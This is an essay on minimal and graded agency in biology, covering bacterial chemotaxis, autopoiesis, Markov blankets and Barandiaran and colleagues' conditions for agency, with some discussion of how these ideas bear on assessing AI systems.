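# Minimal and graded agency in biology, and its use for assessing AI systems

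## What agency means, and what it is to have more or less of it

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a system that has it. In everyday speech and most philosophy of action, the clear cases are people doing things on purpose. Over the past two decades, some biologists and philosophers have also applied the word to animals, plants and single cells, and have had to explain what it could mean there. Some look for minimal agency, the least a system must have or do to count as an agent. Many also treat agency as graded, so that a beetle may have more of it than a bacterium, and a person more than either. How one judges these ideas depends on what one counts as acting, and the account of action that philosophers usually start from excludes bacteria.

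### The standard theory of action

That account goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. Both held that an event is an action only if somebody did it intentionally under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which they did intentionally.

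Davidson also laid the ground for a causal account of what makes the event intentional, which philosophers now call the standard theory. On this theory, the agent's own mental states, such as a wish to see and a belief about the switch, must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson's example of a climber shows why it matters how they cause it. The climber is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to get rid of the weight. This intention so unnerves the climber that the rope slips. The intention caused the movement, but the climber did not let go intentionally.

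This account leaves out a great deal if it is meant to cover all agency. It requires a system to have desires, beliefs or intentions, which most philosophers understand as representations with a content (that the switch is by the door, say), and to be able to combine them in reasoning. Hardly anyone thinks a bacterium meets these requirements. Philosophers disagree about animals. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires language, so only human beings qualify. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff would credit an animal with beliefs where that best explains its behaviour, but the best explanation can be hard to identify. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not represent anything, sometimes explains as much as a desire. Philosophers disagree about machines for a similar reason. Daniel Dennett held that ascribing mental states to a system is appropriate whenever it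 yields good predictions, as it easily does for a chess program. Those who think a system must also have the right internal states find it far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

A defender of the theory can reply that it covers one important kind of agency, the intentional kind, and leaves room for simpler ones. That seems the better reading, but it tells us only what a simple agent lacks. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that the whole approach starts from human intentional action, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Some doubt that biology needs such an account. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, objects in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) that the word "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another. A positive account has to start from something simple creatures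 do, and one case comes up often in the literature.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by turning six to eight stiff, corkscrew-like filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles roughly in place, which leaves it facing a new and largely random direction. Without any attractant, according to the review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about one second and covers about 35 micrometres, many times the length of the cell. A tumble lasts about a tenth of a second.

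The exact figures vary with the strain, the medium and the microscope. Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015), in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, followed 2,551 swimming cells of the strain that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked in their classic 1972 study. They found a characteristic time of 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles. Their cells turned by 57 degrees on average and swam at 40 micrometres per second, compared with 68 degrees and 14 micrometres per second in the 1972 study. Taute and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the growth or swimming medium, and add that the older instrument followed hand-picked cells and could not track the fastest ones.

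The cell can change how soon it tumbles, but it cannot choose a direction. Its tumbles are close to random, and even during a run the jostling of water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. A signalling system inside the cell compares the present concentration of sugar, or another attractant, with the concentration a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell tends to keep running, and if not, it tumbles sooner. Biologists call this kind of movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* explains that the method works both where sugar is scarce and where it is plentiful, because the cell compares the present concentration with the recent past and not with a fixed level.

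Macnab and Koshland (1972) argued that a cell might need to compare concentrations over time because random noise could make a comparison between its front and back unreliable. At low concentrations the cell may have only about sixty molecules to detect. That count varies by chance by about its square root, roughly eight, which can be too much for an accurate front-to-back comparison. Macnab and Koshland therefore built an apparatus to test whether cells respond to a change over time alone, with no difference across space. Later work established that *E. coli* does compare over time. However, *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some bacteria crawling on surfaces compare concentrations along their own length.

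The resulting bias is modest. Earlier studies that pooled many cells found that runs up the gradient were about 1.5 times as long as runs down it, and a later study of 23 individual *Salmonella* cells, *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, found several that showed no difference. Even a ratio of 1.5 is enough for a cell to climb the gradient. Suppose every run points either straight up or straight down, with equal probability. The cell then spends 60 per cent of its running time going up and 40 per cent going down, so on average it climbs at a fifth of its swimming speed. Real runs mostly point off to one side, so the cell climbs more slowly than this.

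### Four concepts of an agent, and two reasons for using them

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha has pointed out that asking whether a bacterium is an agent means different things depending on which discipline's sense of "agent" we use, and he distinguishes four concepts of agency.

In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. Okasha takes this contrast from Fred Dretske. A rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when an experimenter moves the paw, because then the cause of the movement lies outside the rat. This sense is so loose that dividing cells, beating hearts and many machines count as agents. Species do not, because extinction happens to a species when its members die.

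Okasha's intelligent agent comes from AI textbooks, where it means anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. Nearly every organism qualifies, including a plant that grows towards the light, and so does a thermostat. The rational agent comes from economics, where it means one whose choices are consistent enough to be described as maximising some quantity. For example, if a butterfly prefers one plant to a second for laying its eggs, and the second to a third, it should also prefer the first to the third. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for this kind of consistency. The intentional agent, taken from the standard theory, acts on beliefs, desires and intentions, and human beings are the only example everyone accepts.

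The swimming bacterium is clearly an agent in the minimal and intelligent senses and clearly not in the intentional sense. Whether it chooses in the economist's sense is an open question. Okasha ties choice mainly to creatures with nervous systems, while researchers in basal cognition, who study memory and decision-making in organisms without nervous systems, would attribute it more widely.

Okasha finds two reasons a biologist might want a concept of agency, and the right concept depends on the reason. Some authors hold that organisms really are agents, and that this is part of what sets them apart from genes, organs, species and ecosystems. Others only find it useful to treat organisms as if they were agents when explaining behaviour that evolution has shaped. In Dennett's way of talking, for example, one might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive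 and does not want to waste resources on it, without believing that she has any such thought. Whether a bacterium is an agent would not change if somebody built it from scratch in a laboratory, but an explanation that relied on its evolutionary past would no longer apply. It is still disputed whether evolutionary theory gains anything from the stronger claim that organisms really are agents.

The intentional and rational concepts work well enough for the as-if project, but it is harder to find a concept that suits the stronger claim. The concept of an intelligent agent comes closest because it captures flexible, goal-directed behaviour, but it also applies to the immune system and single organelles, so it does not single out organisms. Okasha suggests that it lacks autonomy, which in the biological literature means roughly that a system's processes depend on and sustain one another, not that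 the system runs unsupervised. Several of the accounts that biologists now debate are attempts to add autonomy.

### Three ways for agency to come in degrees

"Graded" is as ambiguous as "agent". It can mean that all agents sit on one scale, that they differ along several independent dimensions, or that a system must cross a threshold to be an agent and can then have more or less agency.

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, defend a single scale of agency. They think behaviour is goal-directed when a larger structure, which they call a field, guides a smaller thing within it. For example, polarised light in the sky guides a dung beetle away from the dung pile, and beetles that wear a small shield blocking their view of the sky cannot find their way. On this view, an agent has such pairs inside its own body. A broad pattern of neural activity, for instance, guides a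 motor centre, which in turn guides muscles. A thing controls itself more when it has more levels of nesting and more such systems running side by side. A falling rock has next to no agency, a bacterium some, a beetle much more and a human the most. A hurricane has a little, because its rotating winds shape the eye within it. Babcock and McShea offer depth of nesting as a rough guide to agency, since a nested structure does not guarantee control.

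Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* rejects a single scale of agency and scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, independence from outside intervention (which Dung calls "autonomy"), the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. One system has more agency than another only if it does better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Otherwise, there may be no answer to which has more. Bacteria have some degree of goal-directedness, independence and direct effect on the world, but they do not plan or act for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores high on everything except direct effect. The bacterium therefore scores higher than the patient on one dimension and much lower on others, and neither can be ranked above the other overall without deciding how to weigh the dimensions. *Agency in Humans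 and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) takes a similar approach with seven capacities. Its example of a creature with a low profile is a sponge larva, which cannot plan but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle.

On a threshold view, a system either is or isn't an agent, and only agents can have more or less agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) requires three conditions together, so a system that meets only two is not even partly an agent. A bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism meets all three. The paper also allows one condition, normativity, to be stronger or weaker, which leaves room for degrees of agency among systems that meet all three. A recent proposal about AI systems, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), likewise treats the minimum as "a floor, not a score".

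Thresholds also need not form a single ranking. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish four conditions that many authors conflate: self-regeneration, goal-directedness, agency proper (which for them requires anticipation) and the ability to remake one's own future possibilities. They arrange these in a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. For example, a machine that pursues goals its makers chose need not be anywhere on the path from self-regeneration to agency. They treat such gaps as a finding about the systems, not a flaw in the classification.

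If the bacterium is moved from the sugar gradient to water where the concentration is the same everywhere, it keeps running and tumbling but no longer heads in any particular direction. Babcock and McShea hold that it now has more agency than before, because nothing outside it is directing it. They expect Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who tie agency to self-maintenance, to say that the movement is probably not agency, because it does nothing to keep the cell alive. The change of water should make little difference on Dung's dimensions, because the cell's capacities have not changed.

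Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because Dung grades what a creature is able to do, while Babcock and McShea grade how much of its behaviour at a given moment comes from within. The real disagreement is about whether agency is independence from the environment or skill in using it. Babcock and McShea accept the odd consequence that a beetle wandering blindly under its shield has more agency than one walking straight, and they say that organisms do best with a middling amount of agency. Their view is consistent, and it may even be right if the aim is to measure self-control. But it is a strange measure for explaining how organisms get what they need, since it rises when the bacterium stops finding food.

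### What the accounts are made of

These accounts combine the same few parts in different ways. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) set three conditions: individuality (the system marks itself off from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (it modulates its interactions with them) and normativity (those interactions can go well or badly by its own standards). Other authors add goal-directedness, flexible control of behaviour, and the scale of the goals a system can pursue. People who assess AI systems have used this list partly because it gives them something more definite to check. Another reason is that computing uses "agent" freely, in a sense that fits poorly with the philosophical one, as Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a machine learning paper, builds directly on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition to ask which systems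 have agency.

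## Individuality as a condition of agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde put individuality first because their other two conditions presuppose it. Before a system can modulate its interactions with its surroundings, or succeed and fail by its own standards, there must be a system, and something must determine its boundary. They argue that an agent's own activity does this. An agent must be an individual for itself, meaning that it would be one even if no observer picked it out, though it need not be aware of being one.

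### Borrowed and owned identity

A gas in a container has no limits of its own, only those of the container. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp form a "workplace" only because they are useful to the person who works there. A clock has more unity because its parts are physically linked, but Barandiaran and colleagues point out that what belongs to it "as a clock" still depends on someone's interest in telling the time. They see most robots the same way. A robot's parts hold together mechanically, but its designer judges the whole by a standard useful to the designer.

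A cell's reactions produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going by holding their ingredients together. The cell also determines what its environment is, because its organisation fixes which outside chemicals can feed or harm it.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that not every identity can depend on observers. An artefact has an identity only because people give it one and keep remembering it as the same thing, so its identity depends on theirs. If their identity depended on further observers, the identity of those observers would need explaining too, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some things have an identity that Jonas called "owned by, not loaned to its subject". He held that living things do.

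This argument shows that something must individuate itself, since not every identity can be assigned by something else. Barandiaran and colleagues need the stronger conclusion that every agent must do so, but the regress would also stop if people individuated both themselves and robots. The stronger conclusion requires the further premise that agency is a fact about the system and not about how others see it. Anyone who treats agency as a useful way of predicting behaviour, as Dennett does, can reject that premise. Those who accept it need a way to tell whether a system or an observer sets the system's boundary.

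### From autopoiesis to a network criterion

Most attempts to find a criterion for individuality descend from the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) sets out their two-part definition. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components continually regenerate the network. The components also form a concrete unit in space, with a boundary that the network itself makes. Theorists call the circular dependence among the processes operational closure. An operationally closed system can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food.

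Others reached similar ideas by different routes, and *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) compares several of these. Robert Rosen required that a system's own components produce all of its functional components. Stuart Kauffman, studying the origin of life, showed that self-sustaining networks of reactions arise readily once a mixture of chemicals is rich enough. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio concentrate on constraints, which are fairly stable structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that channel other processes. In their theory of organisational closure, each constraint must be regenerated by processes that depend on the other constraints.

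These theorists disagree about whether self-production, or autopoiesis, comes in degrees. Some hold that a system becomes more autonomous as its processes grow more complex. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains that Di Paolo treats autopoiesis as all or nothing, but thinks adaptivity, the ability to improve one's situation when conditions turn bad, comes in degrees. On that view, a system could produce itself but be unable to respond to a threat, which would make it an individual but not an agent.

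Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 criterion keeps the idea of a network of processes but doesn't require the processes to be chemical. Each process must depend on at least one other in the network and enable at least one other, and each would run down if isolated from the rest. They call such a system autonomous, and they later use this tendency to run down, or precariousness, to help explain where norms come from.

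To see how the criterion works, imagine a simple cell in a warm spring, with five processes going on there:

| Process | Which of the others it depends on | Which of the others it enables | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making catalysts | Membrane upkeep, food drift | Making lipids | System |
| Making lipids (fatty molecules) | Making catalysts, food drift | Membrane upkeep, scum formation | System |
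| Membrane upkeep | Making lipids | Making catalysts | System |
| Food drifting past | None | Making catalysts, making lipids | Environment |
| Scum forming on a rock | Making lipids | None | Neither |

If membrane upkeep stops, the catalysts wash away. Without catalysts the cell makes no lipids, and without lipids it cannot repair the membrane. The loop also breaks down if either of the other two processes stops, so all three belong to the system. A process can be necessary to a system without belonging to it. The cell would die if food stopped drifting past, but the drift is not part of the cell, because it would continue if the cell disappeared.

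The 2009 definition limits a system's environment to outside processes that both affect the system and are affected by it. The drift of food qualifies because the cell feeds on the food and thins it out. The scum does not qualify because it makes no difference to the cell. Read strictly, the definition also excludes the heat of the spring, which the cell needs but does not affect, though this can hardly be the intention.

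*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes a similar case, an amoeba with a closed network of four processes. Disrupting any one of them eventually stops the others, and the amoeba disintegrates irreversibly. The paper adds that a system may have a back-up for some process, so stopping that process does no visible harm even though it belonged to the network. It also notes that vital processes can happen across or outside the membrane, so the edge of the network need not coincide with the edge of the body.

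### How many individuals the criterion finds

*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (Brown and Vittadello, 2024) expresses a closely related criterion mathematically, using graphs in which each point is a process. An arrow runs from one process to another if the second would not happen without the first and the two interact directly for some time. A graph is closed if every point has an arrow from another point and an arrow to another point.

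They prove that every closed graph contains a cycle. The first point on the longest path that visits no point twice must have an incoming arrow. That arrow must come from a point already on the path, since otherwise the path could have been longer, so it completes a cycle. They also show that closed graphs in general consist of cycles joined by paths.

This is a problem for the 2009 wording. Suppose the scum on the rock feeds a second cell. Scum formation now depends on one process and enables another, so the two cells and the scum together count as a single system, although the first cell would do just as well without the second. One can exclude this case by requiring every process to depend, directly or indirectly, on every other, which may be what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by "interdependent". But if each cell fed the other, the pair would count as one individual, and so would each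 cell. The criterion needs a further rule for choosing between them, or it must allow individuals inside individuals.

It also admits things that few people would call individuals in the required sense. A candle's flame melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it burning. Even a pendulum clock contains a loop, because the pendulum needs regular pushes from the escapement and the escapement needs the pendulum to release it. Montévil and Mossio's version is stricter and excludes the clock, since nothing in a clock remakes its cogs. Brown and Vittadello note that candles and tornadoes close a loop of processes but not necessarily a loop of constraints. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that individuality is only one of three conditions, and that a flame does nothing to adjust its supply of wax. That reply protects their definition of agency, but individuality still looks less special than Jonas's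 argument suggested.

A network can also lose its closure and then regain it. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules, some patterns persist or travel across the grid. Randall Beer analysed these patterns as closed networks. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that, under Beer's account, a pattern has lost its identity if its closure breaks, even if it later recovers. Requiring only the potential for closure would avoid this, but the account would then need another criterion for when that potential is enough.

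The criterion also leaves some role for the observer, since a biochemist and an ecologist would draw different graphs of the same bird. Brown and Vittadello reply that each arrow represents a claim about a real dependence, which experiments can check. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise treat diagrams of closure as proposals that researchers must test by intervening in the physical system. This seems a fair answer to the regress, because whether the membrane fails when the lipids run out does not depend on which processes observers choose to ask about.

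### Habits as individuals

Because the criterion is not defined in chemical terms, it could apply to brain activity, behaviour or social life. Habits are the most developed example. Performing a habit strengthens the disposition behind it, which makes the next performance more likely, and a neglected habit fades. A habit keeps itself going much as a cell does, but through movement and sensation.

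Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran turned this idea into a computer model in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2022) describes a later version, which simulates a robot with two wheels and two sensors. The controller has no task. As the robot moves, the controller records the state of its sensors and motors and how that state was changing. When the robot returns to a similar state, it moves roughly as it did before, and in an unfamiliar state it moves at random. Each record starts with a weight of 1,000 and loses 5 per unit of time, so it lasts about 200 units unless the robot returns to that state, which adds weight. Egbert and Barandiaran compare the result to paths across a lawn, which survive only where enough people keep walking.

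They ran ten simulations in which the robot sensed light and ten in which it sensed sound, and analysed in detail one of each that showed a wide variety of habits. In the run with light, the robot developed several habits, following the moving lamp in some and avoiding it in others. One habit dominated from about time 750 to 1,200 and returned briefly three times near the end. Some other runs quickly settled into a single pattern and stayed there.

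In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) tested the 2009 definition with a very similar controller. Egbert argued that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist. To judge what kind of adaptation this was, Egbert compared it with two forms of bacterial chemotaxis, one that depends on the cell's metabolism and one that does not.

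In Egbert's analysis, the individual is therefore the habit, not the robot. The habit needs the robot's body, rather as a cell needs the spring, and one robot may contain several such individuals. Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed for autonomous systems that overlap in the same material, but had not said how to count them. In the 2022 study, Egbert and Barandiaran picked out the habits by hand, from plots of which records the robot kept revisiting. This falls well short of the 2009 paper's ideal, a definition that one could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables. The 2009 paper also leaves open whether tools, or features of the surroundings that come to depend on the agent, belong to the agent. In reviewing the definition, Egbert draws attention to another unclear point, how the interactional asymmetry condition relates to the normativity condition.

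The model shows that a self-sustaining pattern can form in behaviour and compete with others. It is weaker evidence that such a pattern owns its identity in Jonas's sense. The fragility the pattern has to overcome comes from a rule the programmers wrote to make unused records fade, whereas a cell's molecules break down without anyone's help.

Tomczyk finds a similar dependence in larger systems. A group of people, or a system made up of people and a device, can meet the three conditions without being alive as a whole, but Tomczyk thinks it does so because its parts include self-producing human beings.

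### Markov blankets as boundaries

A quite different approach looks for boundaries in statistics. It comes from work on the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which starts from the observation that living creatures keep returning to much the same states. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) divides it into sensory states, which the inside does not cause directly, and active states, which the outside does not cause directly. The defining condition is that, once we know the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other:

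P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Suppose a receptor on a cell's surface matches the sugar level 90 per cent of the time, and the chemistry inside matches the receptor 80 per cent of the time. If we know only that sugar is plentiful, the probability that the chemistry inside is active is 74 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If we know only that sugar is scarce, it is 26 per cent. But if we know the receptor is on, the probability is 80 per cent whatever the sugar level, so the receptor screens the inside off from the sugar.

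This measure is attractive because it is general. It requires no list of processes and no biology, and *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) applies it to any object, thing or person. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) goes further and holds that anything that exists as a system must have this kind of independence from the rest of the world.

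One problem is that real boundaries often fail the test. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports that even a system that touches its environment only through a physical boundary will in general have no Markov blanket. Activity circulating between inside and outside creates correlations that the boundary's present state does not account for. In the example, the chemistry inside may still carry traces of sugar that the receptor no longer registers. Defenders have replied that these results concerned linear systems, which are poor models of life, and that blankets may appear in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours.

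Critics also object that many systems have too many blankets, and that flames and organisms constantly exchange matter across moving boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes these difficulties to the assumption that a blanket is fixed. Its method lets the blanket move, so it can identify objects whose boundaries shift or are temporary.

Markov blankets began as a feature of statistical models, used to identify which variables a modeller can ignore. The most basic objection, which Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, is to treating this feature of a model as a boundary in the world. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) replied in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that there are intermediate positions. A blanket may usefully approximate a real boundary,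 and modellers can add what matters about a particular boundary, including the self-producing processes of a living cell.

On that reply, blankets are legitimate tools, but the statistics do not supply the self-production. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all admit the same kind of statistical description, which cannot by itself identify the ones that produce their own boundaries. This matters more for Jonas's question than any technical difficulty, because a blanket around a pendulum does not give the pendulum an identity of its own. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) sensibly distinguishes autopoiesis and related processes, which generate the boundary, from the blanket, which describes it formally. It also points to attempts to derive blankets from organisational closure. If these succeed, researchers could use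 statistics to find the edges of self-producing systems instead of tracing them process by process, as they have to now.

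## Interactional asymmetry, or acting rather than being acted upon

A swimming bacterium pushes on the water, and the water pushes back just as hard. Any individual exchanges matter, energy and forces with its surroundings, and the physics of these exchanges does not determine which side is acting. Yet we say that a live bacterium swims, while a dead one drifts. Barandiaran and colleagues' second condition for agency, interactional asymmetry, addresses this difference by requiring an agent to be a source of activity. They reject explanations of the asymmetry based on energy or statistics and propose their own.

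### Supplying the energy

On the energetic account, which draws on work by Stuart Kauffman and by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, an agent gathers energy and channels it into processes that help keep it going. A cell does this by using reactions that release energy to drive reactions that need it, which lets it pump ions across its membrane against the direction they would flow on their own. A cell that bursts because water floods in does no such work. The account also distinguishes a bacterium's swimming from its drifting, because its own metabolism powers the flagella it swims with.

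The view that the source of an action is whatever supplies most of the energy has trouble with a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which steers with slight movements of its wings. On this view, gliding to a perch is something the wind does to the bird, while flapping there is something the bird does. A defender could reply that the bird supplies the energy for the wing movements, and that these determine where it ends up. That is true, but it makes the bird the source because its movements affect the flight, not because of the energy they use. An energy measure would also rate a clumsy flier as more active than a skilful one, because much of the skill in flying is using outside forces to save energy.

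### Predicting what happens next

On a statistical account, a system is the source of an interaction if changes in the mechanisms that produce its behaviour regularly come before changes in its environment and help to predict them. Researchers have several measures of this influence, but Barandiaran and colleagues note that they usually assume that the statistics of the data stay constant over time and that the system is only weakly nonlinear. Living things may often violate both assumptions.

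Their main objection compares a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with one who falls off the same cliff. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the two bodies move in much the same way. Only the dive is an action, and the difference occurs in a split second at the edge. A statistical measure would probably miss it without a large sample of nearly identical jumps and falls. This objection is practical, and better data could in principle overcome it.

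A deeper problem is that prediction does not establish causation. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm but does not cause it. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) point out in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* that two systems can share information because something else drives them both. Finding out whether one system affects the other takes an intervention, which means changing the first and seeing whether the second responds.

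### Changing the terms of the interaction

The 2009 proposal asks for less than causation. It allows that the coupling between agent and environment is symmetrical, and looks for the asymmetry in who alters the conditions under which the coupling takes place. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

| Symbol | Meaning | For the diver |
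|---|---|---|
| S | State of the agent | Posture and muscle tension |
| E | State of the environment | Ground, air and sea around the diver |
| dS/dt, dE/dt | How fast each state is changing | Movement of the body and its surroundings |
| F, G | Rules that give these rates from both states | The mechanics of standing or falling |
| Q | All the conditions and constraints on the coupling, including those inside each system | Gravity, body weight, the shape of the cliff, support underfoot |
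| p | The part of Q that the agent alters | Support underfoot |
| Δp | The change in p | From support to no support |
| T | The interval in which the agent makes the change | The moment of the jump |
| H | The rule by which the agent's state produces the change | How a push of the legs carries the body over the edge |

The first two equations are symmetric, since each side's state changes in a way that depends on both. While the diver stands on the cliff, feet and rock press on each other and little happens. The third equation applies only during the jump, T, when a sequence of muscle movements carries the diver past the edge. The diver loses the support underfoot, which changes Q, and the first two equations now produce a free fall. If someone falls because the edge crumbles, support disappears in the same way and the fall follows the same course, but the change in Q did not come from the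 state of that person's body.

The same push of the legs a few metres back from the edge would only have been a hop, so what an agent can bring about depends on the rest of Q, much of which it cannot control, as the diver cannot control gravity. The account also covers the gliding bird, which changes the angle of its wings and lets the wind carry it. An agent need only be able to modulate at certain times, and in the extreme case it need only be able to stop an interaction.

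### Whether the asymmetry depends on the notation

Barandiaran and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own proposal. The modeller can often choose which quantities to treat as parameters and which as variables. Someone could treat the support under the diver's feet as another variable, include it in E, and describe everything with a larger pair of equations. This would remove both the third equation and the asymmetry.

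Part of their answer is that some constraints are non-holonomic, meaning they cannot be integrated into a fixed relation between positions. A rolling wheel, the textbook example, cannot slide sideways, yet by rolling and turning it can reach any spot on the floor, so the limit on how it moves cannot be restated as a limit on where it can be. They regard the diver's relation to the cliff edge as non-holonomic too. This limits what a modeller can rewrite, but it does not show which side is acting, since a wheel rolling down a hill also obeys such a constraint.

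However, the difference between the two people on the cliff remains when the notation changes. In either description, keeping still would have kept the diver on the cliff but would not have saved the other person. The larger description does cast doubt on the claim that only one side sets the terms of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent modulates the coupling systematically and repeatedly, whereas the environment typically does not, though it may do so by accident. But the tide covers and uncovers a mussel bed twice a day, which is as systematic and repeated as anything the mussels do. The tide differs from the mussels in that its changes do nothing to keep the tide going. This supports Barandiaran and colleagues' suggestion that progress will probably require tying asymmetry to norms. They also raise the possibility of comparing the complexity of the mechanisms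 that generate behaviour with the complexity of the coupling.

The same difficulty affects *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025), which sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems, in which they include the ordinary thermostat, react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have internal states that carry traces of past inputs, but combine past and present by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues think only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them need be. Their condition resembles Δp = H_T(S), applied to how a system processes its inputs. But if one counts the changing parameters as further internal states, a Class III system becomes a Class II system with more states and a fixed rule. Since Kagan and colleagues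 want agency to be a property of the system and not of an observer's frame of reference, they need a principled way to distinguish states from parameters.

### More and less asymmetry

The 2009 paper treats asymmetry as a condition that a system either meets or fails, and makes it easy to meet. Its equations nevertheless suggest three ways in which a system could have more asymmetry: it could be able to alter a larger part of Q, alter that part more often, or make alterations that last longer.

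These dimensions do not always go together. A bacterium can change little apart from the timing of its tumbles, but it does so every second or so while it swims. A diver changes almost everything about the coupling in an instant, but can then only adjust posture until reaching the water. A mussel that shuts its shell at low tide makes one simple change that lasts for hours. A person can clearly alter more of the coupling than a bacterium can, but there is no obvious way to rank the mussel against the bacterium without deciding how much each dimension counts. The first dimension also has the notation problem, since the number of conditions a system can change depends on how finely the modeller divides them up.

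### Attempts to measure it

Some researchers have tried to measure this asymmetry with a single number. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) treats an interaction as a series of steps in which a state and an action lead to a next state. It compares the uncertainty about the next state, given the state and action, with the uncertainty about the state and action, given the next state. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports the difference between these two uncertainties for 21 trained agents controlling a simulated running robot. The average was −0.56. The paper interprets this to mean that the next state is harder to predict than the state and action are to recover, and attributes this to active control.

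This is a doubtful measure of who acts. In Shannon's information theory, the uncertainty left in one variable once the other is known is its total uncertainty minus the information the two share. The shared information is the same in both directions, so subtracting one remaining uncertainty from the other cancels it. The result shows only whether the next states varied more than the state–action pairs did.

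Directed information does better because it respects the order of events. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use it to split the information that passes between agent and environment into two flows. Empowerment is the agent's influence on what it later observes, and plasticity is the influence of its observations on what it does. For whole sequences of actions A and observations O, the two flows add up exactly to the total information they share:

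I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

Suppose someone presses one of two keys at random a hundred times, and a lamp lights up each time to match. A hundred bits flow outward and none inward. If instead the lamp lights at random and the person copies it on the next press, 99 bits flow inward and none outward. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if both its empowerment (its influence on its environment) and its plasticity (its environment's influence on it) are above zero. A thermostat in a room meets this condition. They also note that, in their formalism, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so the environment's empowerment is the agent's plasticity. Someone must therefore decide which side is the agent before using these quantities to measure influence in each direction.

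Other measures use a system's known mechanism instead of a record of its behaviour. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures that moved left or right to catch or avoid falling blocks. Each had a network of at most eight on–off units (two sensors, two motors and four hidden units). For each of three conditions, they evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations. They worked out from the wiring which units had caused each movement, and how much of the causal strength came from hidden units rather than sensors.

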